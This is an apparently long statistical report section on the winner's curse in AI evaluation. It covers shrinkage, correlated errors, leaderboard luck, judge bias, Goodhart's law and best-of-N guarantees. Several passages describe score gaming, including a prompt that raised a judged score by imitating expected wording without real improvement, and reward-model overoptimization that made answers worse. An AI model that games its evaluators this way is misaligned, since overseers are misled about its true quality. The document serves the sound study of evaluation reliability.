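| 16 | 1 | 82.5 | 76.2 | 78.8 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 25 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 92.9 | 81.5 | 86.2 | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

When each candidate is judged once, increasing the pool from 16 to 1,000 raises the winning score by about 10 points but the winner's quality by only about 5, so half of the apparent gain is luck. As long as the errors are random and equally large for every candidate, searching more widely still produces better winners, though their scores overstate their quality by more.

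### Shrinkage

The expression μ + r(S − μ) also corrects scores, a method called shrinkage because it pulls each score toward the mean. It lowers a winning score of 82.5 from one judgement to 76.2, the winner's average quality in the first row of the table.

The formula can correct for the winner's curse without depending on which candidate won, because the scores alone determine the winner. Once we have used a candidate's score to estimate its quality, learning that no other score was higher tells us nothing more about that candidate. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction of this kind, which starts from a prior distribution for the true values and ranks the options by their corrected estimates.

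Shrinkage can change the winner when candidates have different numbers of judgements. Suppose one candidate scores 85 on a single judgement and another averages 80 over 25. With the numbers above, r is 0.5 for the first and 0.96 for the second, so the corrected scores are 77.5 and 79.6, and the second candidate wins. If every candidate has the same number of judgements, shrinkage changes the scores but not their order.

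Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the distributions. With many candidates, a team can estimate them. The mean of all the scores gives μ, repeated judgements give σ_E, and subtracting σ_E²/m from the variance of the scores gives σ_Q². With four candidates, these estimates are crude. The method also assumes that the winner comes from the same bell curve as the rest, so it will mark down a candidate that really is exceptional.

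### When candidates share their errors

κ_N applies to independent errors, and the errors of real candidates are rarely independent. Smith and Winkler illustrate the difference with two equally good options, each of which the decision maker is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and that one wins. If the two errors are always the same, the winning estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overstatement is zero.

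For candidates whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the noise splits into a part that every candidate shares and a part that each has to itself. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it can't affect which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate part contributes:

average overstatement = κ_N × σ_E × √(1 − ρ) / √m

Models tested on the same questions usually have positively correlated errors, because an easy set of questions raises all their scores. A correlation of 0.75 between their errors halves the overstatement.

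ρ is hard to measure because the same models and scores can give different estimates, depending on how the questions are weighted and resampled. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, trained five variants of one small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Over all the questions pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90. But a leaderboard that gives both tests equal weight ranks models by the mean of two accuracies, and the smaller test causes 91% of the random variation in that mean. The variants agreed much less on mathematics, so the correlation of the ranked score was only 0.46. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, it rose to 0.92. By the formula above, the overstatement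 would be 73% of the independent value at a correlation of 0.46 and 28% at 0.92.

Yang and Chen apply this to developers who privately test several variants and publish only the best. Their reference case is 27 variants, the number Meta reportedly tested before one Llama 4 release. At the correlations they consider plausible, 27 variants require the same statistical allowance as 5 to 19 independent ones.

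For prompts, the shared part may be larger still. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) reports that pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Prompts written by a language model added less variety per prompt than handwritten prompts or paraphrases. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overshot by so much that it was worse than no correction.

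The same study found an overstatement of up to 8.8 percentage points when the best of 100 prompts was chosen on 100 test items. So few effective draws are unlikely to produce an overstatement that large. Accuracy on 100 items has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so an overstatement of 8.8 would take about 16 independent candidates. The direction of the finding is plausible, but the counts of effective draws are probably too low for at least some of the pools.

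### How large the effect is in current evaluations

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how often the top model on a leaderboard is really the best. It repeatedly resamples the test prompts in benchmark data calibrated to six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The reported winner was truly the best model in 0% to 58% of cases, depending on the task.

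That is a strict test, because a winner that is even a tenth of a point worse than the best model counts as a failure. When dozens of models are nearly tied, the top-ranked one will usually not be the best, but the selection loss will usually be small. This matters little to someone who only wants a good model, but a developer who claims to have the best one has much less support than the ranking suggests. In Yang and Chen's audit of an earlier version of the leaderboard, 391 of the 394 cases in which one developer's model ranked just above another's lacked statistical support, even before adjusting for selection.

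Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement itself on 14 benchmarks. Their method imitates the selection on data whose average is known. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the tasks at random, with replacement, and rank the models on this smaller set.
2. Take the top model's score on the draw and subtract its score on all 500 tasks. The difference is how much luck helped it win the draw.
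3. Average this difference over 5,000 draws.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.

The draws are smaller than the full set so that chance differences between nearly tied models in the original data have less influence on which model wins.

In a snapshot from February 2026, two systems shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, a score that was 0.9 points too high by the method's estimate. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a 50-task part of LiveBench. For AlpacaEval 2, where a language model is the judge, the estimate was 0.54 points over 805 tasks. That estimate covers only the luck of which tasks were in the set and leaves out any change in the verdicts from running the judge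 again.

To check the method, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. The method can overcorrect. In a simulation of two models 10 points apart, it subtracted 0.18 points when the true overstatement was less than 0.01.

The effect is harder to measure when a program searches for the best prompt and the team reports the winner's score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this with 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They used two search programs to produce shortlists of prompts, then chose among the shortlisted prompts using a separate set of questions. The winning prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the program.

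Most of that gap comes from the choice of reference value rather than from a winner's curse. The reference value is the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt at random from the shortlist, somewhat favoring better ones. At the setting used, a prompt that is 10 percentage points more accurate gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. A good prompt should beat that average even on new questions. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method's score with its own performance on fresh data, the winning prompt's score was off by 0.22 points on average, and the score from their own method, SIREN, by 0.24.

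The low figure makes sense because the search programs never saw the questions used for the final choice. The 8.8-point overstatement in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* came from choosing and reporting on the same 100 items. That overstatement shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√m, as the formula predicts.

### Fresh data and inference on winners

The simplest fix is to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another. The new errors had no part in the choice, so they average zero again and the new score is unbiased. However, this leaves fewer questions for choosing, which increases the selection loss. SIREN splits the questions ten times and averages the results, which makes them depend less on any one split. If a team changes its candidates after seeing the result, the second set becomes part of the selection and no longer gives an unbiased score.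 This problem grows in loops with many rounds.

When there is no fresh data, a team can correct for the fact that the candidate won. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey worked out how to do this in 2024, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains their method. A candidate wins only if its score is above the runner-up's, so the winner's score follows a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true quality at which the observed score would be the median of that cut-off curve.

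For example, suppose the candidates' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the winner scores 80. If the runner-up scored 77, the corrected estimate is still 80.0, because the cut-off removes almost nothing. The estimate falls to 79.7 if the runner-up scored 79, and to 73.2 if the runner-up scored 79.9. A candidate of much lower quality would rarely score above 79.9, but when it did, it would usually be by a very small margin, like the winner's margin here.

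Few people would believe that a candidate with a score of 80 and a typical error of 1 point has a true quality of 73. The confidence intervals also become extremely wide in this situation, which *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) calls the exploding interval problem. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore proposed a hybrid method. It starts with intervals around the scores that are wide enough to cover every candidate's true quality at once. For 16 candidates and 95% confidence, that means 2.95 points on either side of each score instead of the usual 1.96. The correction for winning then applies only inside the winner's interval, so the estimate in this example couldn't fall below about 77.

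The hybrid's intervals have the promised coverage on average over all selections, but no longer for each particular candidate that might win (*Infer-and-widen, or not?*, 2024). The hybrid also divides its permitted error rate between the two steps, so it never quite returns to the ordinary interval, even when the winner is so far ahead that it needs no correction (Zrnic and Fithian, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, 2024).

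### Sets of plausible winners

All of these methods correct the winner's score. To show how uncertain the choice of winner is, *The Leaderboard Lottery* uses a method called multiple comparisons with the best, which replaces the single winner with a set of models that could each be the best. It resamples the prompts, keeping all the models' results on each prompt together so that shared difficulty cancels. It then uses the resamples to estimate how far the best model could fall behind the leader by chance, and keeps every model within that distance. In tests, the sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time, but they held 8 to 35 models each.

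Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues reach a similar result by grouping models whose plausible ranks overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, the top group contained 13 of the 173 models with 80% rank intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. A team can then choose the cheapest model in the top group, or use its remaining judgements only on the models in that group.

### Why these repairs leave bias in place

All of these methods assume that a candidate's errors average zero before selection. The 2-point length bias from the first section violates that assumption, and fresh questions don't remove it because the judge adds the same 2 points again. Shrinkage will treat those points as a real difference in quality, and the corrected intervals will narrow around the inflated score as the number of questions grows. If the model with the long answers is really 1 point worse than its rival, then with enough questions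 only that model will remain in the set of plausible winners.

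## What a small systematic bias does to the top of a ranking

How much quality is lost to a small systematic bias depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. When they are nearly identical, the bias can erase most of the improvement that selection could have produced. Even when little quality is lost, candidates with the feature the judge favors take more than their share of first places, and that share often rises as the pool grows.

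### A model with quality, bias and noise

Suppose that Q, B and E are independent and each follows a bell curve. A bias that every candidate shares cannot change the order, so we can let B average zero. With m judgements per candidate, the scores have the variance:

σ_S² = σ_Q² + σ_B² + σ_E²/m

The highest of N scores is on average κ_N σ_S above the mean, where κ_N is the average largest of N standard normal draws. That lead comes from quality, bias and noise in proportion to their variances, so for a pool with mean quality μ:

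winner's average quality = μ + κ_N × σ_Q² / σ_S

winner's average bias = κ_N × σ_B² / σ_S

winner's average noise = κ_N × (σ_E²/m) / σ_S

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the same model for hiring, peer review and model leaderboards. The winner's score overstates its quality by the sum of the score's bias and noise.

More judgements shrink the noise term toward zero, which makes σ_S smaller. This raises both the winner's average quality and its average bias, because these lasting differences between candidates then have more influence on the ranking.

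### When bias outweighs noise

Bias contributes more than noise to the winner's score once σ_B² is larger than σ_E²/m, which happens when:

m > σ_E² / σ_B²

The judge whose marks have a standard deviation of 5 gives long answers 2 extra points. If half the candidates are long, this bias has a standard deviation of 1 across candidates, which exceeds the noise in a candidate's average mark after more than 25 judgements. Beyond that point, even unlimited judging would remove less than half of the remaining error variance.

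Real judges may reach this point sooner. In Yagubyan's experiment with two small OpenAI models, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from rerunning the judge and 55.3% from differences between questions. Yagubyan attributes the 55.3% to differences in quality, but it would also include any bias that repeats on every run. If bias made up a tenth of that share, it would outweigh the noise once about eight judgements were averaged.

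The crossover could come even earlier in *MÖVE*, where scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns. If all of the variation between judges were bias toward particular outputs, that bias would exceed the noise even with a single judgement. But some of it is only a difference in strictness, since on one metric Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823.

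### Spread-out and near-identical candidates

Dividing the winner's lead over the average candidate by the best available candidate's lead, κ_N σ_Q, gives the share of the possible gain that selection captures:

share captured = σ_Q / σ_S

The pool size N cancels out, so the share is the same in a larger pool. The share depends heavily on the spread of quality, as two pools of 100 candidates show. In both pools, the mean quality is 0, the bias has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the noise has averaged out.

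| | Spread-out candidates (σ_Q = 1) | Near-identical candidates (σ_Q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best available quality | 2.51 | 0.25 |
| Winner's quality | 2.40 | 0.08 |
| Selection loss | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of the possible gain lost | **4%** | **68%** |
| Overstatement | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The spread-out pool might be answers of very different quality to one hard question. The near-identical pool might be checkpoints from late in a training run, where bias accounts for 90% of the variance in scores, so the ranking mostly reflects the judge's bias toward each checkpoint.

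The absolute losses, 0.11 and 0.17, are much closer together than the percentages, because there is little to lose when candidates are nearly identical. In this model the absolute loss is largest when σ_Q is about 0.79 times σ_B, where it reaches 0.30 κ_N σ_B, or 0.23 for these 100 candidates. A team that makes one choice can usually accept a loss of this size, but a team trying to add up many small improvements, each chosen by the judge, loses about two-thirds of its progress.

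*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of each kind of pool. Five language models answered the questions in two benchmarks and then scored all the answers, including their own. On MT-Bench, scored from 1 to 10, the three strongest models were nearly tied. Averaged over the five judges, Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.75, GPT-5.2 scored 8.72 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.61. GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points higher than Gemini's, Gemini scored its own 0.17 points higher than GPT-5.2's, and Llama 3.3 70B scored Claude's highest.

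Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score to the choice of judge, mostly because some judges are stricter than others. For the top three models, the judges' average marks have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Subtracting each judge's average leaves disagreements about particular models of about 0.15 points, which is still more than the 0.14 points between first and third place. Disagreements of that size would outweigh the noise in these scores after about 30 questions, and MT-Bench has 80. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew one judge at random, that judge's top model differed from the panel's in 51% of draws.

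On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support scored from 1 to 5, Claude led by half a point. Four of the five judges ranked all the models in the same order, and a single judge chosen at random picked a different winner from the panel in only 20% of draws. These figures measure disagreement with the panel, so they don't reflect any bias that all five judges share.

### A limit on the loss

A simple bound holds for any distribution of quality. Suppose that there is no noise and that no candidate's bias is larger than ε in either direction. Let w be the winner and b the best candidate. Since w won, its score is at least as high as b's:

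Q_w + B_w ≥ Q_b + B_b

Rearranging gives the selection loss:

Q_b − Q_w ≤ B_w − B_b ≤ 2ε

The loss is largest when the winner gets the full bonus, the best candidate gets the full penalty, and the two are almost 2ε apart in quality. The 2ε limit depends only on the range of the bias, so it is the same for ten candidates as for ten million. If long answers get 2 extra points and short ones get none, the judge cannot pick an answer more than 2 points worse than the best.

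The bound depends on a cap on the largest bias in the pool, but a team usually knows only the typical bias. A cap on the average size gives a weaker bound that grows with N. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 contains a trick that earns full marks whatever the candidate's quality. The average bias over all candidates is tiny, but the chance that the pool contains at least one such candidate is 1% for N = 10, 63% for N = 1,000 and over 99% for N = 5,000. If the pool does contain one, the winner could be almost any quality. Large individual biases do occur. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment by Wahi in which a changed prompt raised a score for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

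### Who the winners are

To see how a bias changes the make-up of the winners, suppose that quality follows the same bell curve in two groups, and the judge gives one group a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations. Let t be the score that one unfavored candidate in N exceeds. A favored candidate needs only a quality of t − 0.2 to reach it, so its chance is higher by the factor:

over-representation = [1 − Φ(t − 0.2)] / [1 − Φ(t)]

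For N = 10, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. About 14% of favored candidates exceed it, compared with 10% of the others, so a favored candidate is 1.4 times as likely to exceed it. This ratio rises to 1.9 for N = 1,000 and 2.6 for N = 1,000,000. If half of all candidates are favored, that half produces 58% of the winners for N = 10, 66% for N = 1,000 and 73% for N = 1,000,000.

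By the bound above, the selection loss is never more than 0.2 standard deviations, and for N = 1,000 it averages only about 0.02. In a large pool, the best candidates from the two groups are usually close in quality, so picking the wrong one lowers quality only slightly.

How quickly the favored group comes to dominate depends on how the number of candidates declines near the top. The bonus lifts favored candidates who are just below the cutoff over it, and the factor depends on how many of them there are relative to those already above. The table shows the effect of the same bonus, 0.2 standard deviations of quality, under four distributions.

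| Distribution of true quality | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (chance of exceeding x is 1/x³) | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Exponential | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Normal | **1.4** | **1.9** | **2.6** |
| Uniform between two limits | 1.6 | 59 | about 58,000 |

If quality follows a power law, the best candidates are so far apart that a fixed bonus hardly affects their ranking. If it follows an exponential distribution, the bonus multiplies a favored candidate's chance of clearing the cutoff by the same factor however high the cutoff is. If it is uniform, the top candidates crowd together just below the limit, and any bonus puts the favored ones among them ahead of everyone else. Tasks with a maximum score, such as a checklist that many answers nearly complete, probably resemble the uniform case.

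Noise weakens the effect because it makes a fixed bonus smaller relative to the spread of scores. Arbuzov explains that in hiring, a noisier final decision selects fewer favored candidates but also leads to worse hires. For the judge with the 2-point length bias, suppose candidate quality has a standard deviation of 5, N = 1,000, and half the answers are long. Long answers then make up about 71% of winners when each answer is judged once and 78% when each is judged 25 times. The extra judging also improves the quality of the winners.

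### What the winners reveal about the bias

At the cutoff, unfavored candidates are better on average than favored ones with the same score. Without noise, the gap in true quality equals the bonus. With noise, Arbuzov shows that this gap shrinks to the bonus times r, the share of the variance within each group that comes from quality. In the example, short answers at the cutoff are 1 point better than long ones after a single judgement (r = 0.5) and 1.9 points better after 25 judgements (r = 0.96).

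Arbuzov simulated the effect of a large bias. The candidates had a median success rate of 5%, and a gate admitted the top 10%. The evaluator raised one group's scores by 0.7 on a log-odds scale and lowered the other's by the same amount. The favored group made up 92% of those admitted, but its admitted members succeeded only 18% of the time, compared with 34% for admitted members of the other group.

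A team can use this to look for bias, a method economists call an outcome test. If experts find that the short answers just above the cutoff are better than the long ones there, the judge may be favoring length. But the gap proves bias only when the two groups have the same average quality. If short answers are better overall, an unbiased but noisy judge still produces a gap of (1 − r) times the difference in averages, because noise added less, on average, to the scores of the short answers just above the cutoff.

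### Kleinberg and Raghavan's result on biased selection

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, studied a committee that undervalues one group of job applicants. Every applicant's quality comes from the same power law, where the chance of exceeding x is x^−(1+δ). There are n favored applicants and αn unfavored ones, and the committee divides each unfavored applicant's quality by β, a number above 1. For large n, the chance that its top pick is unfavored is approximately:

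αβ^−(1+δ) / (1 + αβ^−(1+δ))

With equal groups, a tail of 1/x³ and a β of 1.1, this comes to 43% instead of 50%, whether there are 100 applicants or a million. The effect of the fixed bonus in the table faded under the same power law, but this bias takes a constant percentage off each applicant's quality, so it grows with the quality of the best applicants. The form of the bias therefore matters as much as its size. At the top of a large pool, a judge that adds 2 points to every long answer behaves differently from one that raises the scores of long answers by 2%.

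Their main theorem concerns a rule that reserves one of two finalist places for the unfavored group. American football's Rooney Rule, which requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach, inspired the model. For large n, the rule raises the finalists' total expected quality exactly when β is above a threshold that depends on α and δ. With equal groups and a tail of 1/x³, the threshold is about 1.5, so the committee must undervalue the group by about a third before the rule raises expected quality. If the bias is so strong that every favored applicant ranks above every unfavored one, the rule raises expected quality only when the unfavored group is at least 30% as large as the other.

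Those thresholds are high because the rule also applies when the committee was right. Under a power law, the gap between the second-best favored applicant and the best unfavored one is often wide, so replacing the wrong person can make the shortlist much worse. A team faces the same trade-off if it uses a judge to shortlist two answers for an expert and reserves one place for a short answer.

The trade-off can disappear when quality has a maximum. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the reserved place then raises expected quality once n is large enough, provided the groups are equal in size and the bias keeps every unfavored applicant's rating below some level short of that maximum. As n grows, even a small bias of this kind eventually shuts the unfavored group out of the top places. The gain from reserving a place may still be tiny. If quality is uniformly distributed, the best and second-best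 of n applicants differ on average by only 1/(n + 1) of the range, so the case for the rule in that setting is mostly about who gets chosen.

Unlike Kleinberg and Raghavan's applicants, those in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) can react to the bias. Their strategic behavior widened the disparities in highly selective contests, such as those that choose one in ten. When the candidates are answers, developers can behave strategically if they know what kinds of answers a judge scores highly.

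### When a few errors are very large

In the normal model with independent errors, searching a larger pool always improves the winner's average quality. It does not always do so in other models, which formalize Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how often very large errors occur. The table gives an example in which quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of quality, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The correlation between scores and quality is then about 0.95, whatever the shape of the error's distribution. Each entry is the average quality of the candidates above the cutoff.

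| Candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error (tail of 1/x³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | **0.52** |

To reach a very high score, a bad candidate needs a larger error than a good one. If errors are normally distributed, large ones become rare so quickly that the good candidate's advantage grows as the cutoff rises. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same at every cutoff above 1, so raising the cutoff further doesn't improve the quality of the candidates selected. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as the cutoff rises, and selection becomes no better than picking at random. This happens because an error of 10 is almost as likely as one of 9 and is enough to put any candidate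 at the top.

If quality also follows a power law, the result depends on whether quality or error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selection keeps working when exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error. As a rule of thumb for power-law errors, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between scores and quality. In the example, that means stopping at the top 30%, although quality peaks at about the top 8%, so the rule is safe here but gives up some of the gain.

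Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove similar results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and look for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The distributions looked normal except for Starling on random strings, where the evidence was ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. This suggests light-tailed errors, but the models are old and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

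Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why selecting harder by a reward model's scores eventually made answers worse in experiments that Gao and colleagues reported in 2023. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier cause is that the errors depend on the quality of the answers.

### When the error depends on quality

A judge's errors can do damage even if they have no heavy tail and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exact for candidates more than 1 standard deviation from the mean, but for those in between it makes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Such a judge recognizes excellent and terrible answers but is erratic about mediocre ones. Candidates that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. Raising the cutoff to 2 lowers the average to 0.57, and raising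 it to 4, which about 2% of candidates exceed, lowers it to 0.32. With a perfect judge, the top 2% would average about 2.5.

Average quality eventually climbs back toward 1, because the best of the mediocre candidates need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. Kwa and colleagues state that it returns to 0, which would erase the whole gain. Their example still supports their point, because quality would rise without limit under an independent error of the same size.

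Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the case in which quality and error are both normal but correlated. If c is their covariance and noise is absent, the winner's average quality becomes:

μ + κ_N × (σ_Q² + c) / √(σ_Q² + σ_B² + 2c)

The table applies this to the two pools of 100 candidates from before.

| Correlation between bias and quality | Winner's quality, spread-out candidates | Winner's quality, near-identical candidates |
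|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.45 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 2.40 | 0.08 |
| −0.5 | 2.40 | **−0.05** |

The correlation between the judge's bias and true quality hardly matters when candidates differ widely in quality. When candidates are nearly identical, a correlation of −0.5 makes the winner worse on average than a random pick, and a larger pool makes it worse still. For N = 1,000, the winner's true quality averages −0.06. A negative correlation could arise if the judge gives longer answers higher scores and the wordier checkpoints are slightly weaker.

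In this model, quality falls with N whenever c is below −σ_Q², meaning that the bias drops by more than a point for each extra point of quality. This requires the bias to vary more than quality does. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that it varies less, so they call the normal case benign. That description is accurate for candidates whose quality varies widely, but the last few checkpoints of a training run may well violate the assumption.

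The outcome is worse when errors depend on quality and have a heavy tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, quality is exponential with an average of 1, and the largest errors tend to fall on the worst candidates. If the cutoff admits one candidate in N, the average quality of those admitted is roughly 1/N, so a very selective judge picks almost the worst candidates in the pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with no lower limit on quality in which the average quality of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality.

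These results show that as selection gets stronger, true quality can rise steadily, level off, rise and then fall, or fall and then partly recover. Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that for general-purpose AI a harmful outcome is plausibly the default. The examples here support the first claim, since errors with nearly the same correlation with quality led to averages of 0.98 and 0.52. They don't show that harm is the default, because that depends on the tails of quality and error and on the dependence between them, which few people have measured in current judges. A team with a fixed pool can look for the turning point afterwards by having experts check the winners at several values of N.

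## Best-of-n sampling with a biased judge

Teams usually check a judge on a model's typical answers, but in best-of-N sampling, users see only the answer with the highest score. An error that is rare among typical answers can be up to N times as common among winners, so a judge that is accurate on average can still choose badly.

### How selection multiplies an average error

If a model gives a certain answer with probability p, the chance that the answer appears among N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most N × p. Best-of-N sampling can only return an answer that appears among the samples, so it makes no answer more than N times as likely. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this fact to bound the harm a judge's errors can do. The judge's average error on returned answers is at most N times its average error on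 answers sampled directly from the model.

The error approaches this limit when the judge's mistakes push bad answers to the top. Suppose 1% of answers contain a flaw, such as an invented step in a proof, and the judge ranks every flawed answer above every sound one. A flawed answer then wins whenever the batch contains one, which happens 15% of the time for N = 16 and 63% for N = 100. If the judge overrates flawed answers by 20 points and scores the rest correctly, its average error is 0.2 points on ordinary answers, 3 points on winners out of 16, and 12.7 points on winners out of 100.

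The table is based on two more assumptions: flawed answers are the worst ones, and the judge ranks all the others correctly. Win rate is the chance that the returned answer beats a single ordinary answer from the same model.

| N | A flawed answer wins | Win rate with this judge | Win rate with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 77% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | **82%** | 91% |
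| 16 | 15% | 80% | 94% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | 99% |

This judge orders 98% of ordinary pairs correctly, because it errs only when it compares a flawed answer with a sound one. Yet when it chooses from N = 100 answers, its choice usually loses to an answer picked at random. If a small fraction p of answers have the flaw, the choice's win rate against a random answer falls short of 100% by roughly Np + 1/N. The Np term comes from choosing flawed answers, and the 1/N term comes from having too few answers to choose from. The sum is smallest at N = 1/√p, which is 10 when one answer in 100 is flawed and 100 when one in 10,000 is.

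Capping the judge's largest bias would limit the loss at any N, as the 2ε bound in the previous section shows. The flaw does so much damage here because the judge ranks the worst answers highest.

### A guarantee for win rate

Sriraman and Block's Theorem 3 extends this trade-off to any judge. It compares best-of-N with a target, meaning any way of producing answers that a team would like to match, such as always giving one of the model's best 1% of answers:

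target's win rate − best-of-N's win rate ≲ N × ε × log(1/ε) + E_M, where M = N / log(1/ε)

The symbol ≲ omits a constant factor. The judge's pairwise error, ε, is the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it puts in the wrong order, counting a mistaken or missed tie as half an error. E_M measures how much of the target is out of reach for a method that can make answers at most M times as likely as the model does. For example, a target that always gives a top 1% answer makes those answers 100 times as likely, so E_M is 0.75 for M = 25 and zero for M = 100 or more.

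The term with ε grows with N because a larger pool gives the judge's errors more chances to win. E_M shrinks with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain good answers. The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the target with the closest substitute that makes no answer more than M times as likely as the model does. This costs at most E_M. Judging the substitute by the judge's ranking instead of the true one changes its win rate by at most Mε.
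2. Imitate the substitute by picking from N samples, which fails with a probability of about e^(−N/M). By the judge's own ranking, best-of-N does at least as well, because it takes the top answer from the same samples.
3. Convert best-of-N's win rate from the judge's ranking back to the true one. Since no answer has become more than N times as likely, this costs at most Nε.

The total is (M + N)ε + E_M + e^(−N/M), and setting M = N / log(1/ε) gives the theorem.

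The guarantee is a cautious bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of a target. A target that picks at random from the best tenth of the model's answers has a win rate of 95%. If the judge gets one pair in 1,000 wrong, the bound is smallest near N = 46, where best-of-N falls at most about 7 points short of this target. For the judge in the table, which gets 2% of pairs wrong, the bound never drops below 72 points. That is too loose to be useful, although best-of-10 actually wins 82% of the time.

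Theorem 4 gives a matching lower bound for every method that can only draw answers from the model and see the judge's scores. For any such method, there is a judge with pairwise error of at most ε and a target for which the loss is at least a constant times the smallest value of Mε + E_M. The proof uses a rare set of good answers that the judge does not recognize, so no method can find them reliably. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee for win rate.

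### Why an earlier analysis called best-of-N suboptimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They measured expected reward, which in this report's terms is the average true quality of the returned answer, and they described the judge by its squared error. Let s be the square root of the judge's mean squared error on ordinary answers, and R the highest possible score. Let C be the target's coverage, the average over the target's own answers of how many times likelier the target makes them than the model does. Then, for a large enough N:

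target's expected quality − best-of-N's expected quality ≲ R × C × log(R/s) / N + √N × s

The error term grows with √N because s is the square root of the judge's mean squared error, which selection can multiply by N. With the best choice of N, the loss shrinks in proportion to s^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The theoretical limit for any method is lower, at about √C × s / 4. On a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constants, a judge with s = 0.001 would allow a loss of about 0.01 with best-of-N and 0.001 with an optimal method. Huang and colleagues construct cases where no choice of N improves on s^(2/3), so a sharper proof would not close the gap.

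Both results hold, and Adam Block co-wrote both papers. The results differ on whether best-of-N is optimal because they measure loss differently. Suppose a model's answers score 50 to 60 points, except for one in 1,000 that scores 100. A method that always returns a 60-point answer has a win rate of about 99.9%, but it scores 40 points less than a target that always returns the 100-point answer. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bounds depend on such rare answers, which hardly affect win rate but can dominate an average.

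When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find that best-of-N is close to optimal with a well-chosen N. For graded answers, Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because people usually supply comparisons and a true numerical reward may not exist. They prove that the method Huang and colleagues recommend can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than their own. But they also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in expected reward.

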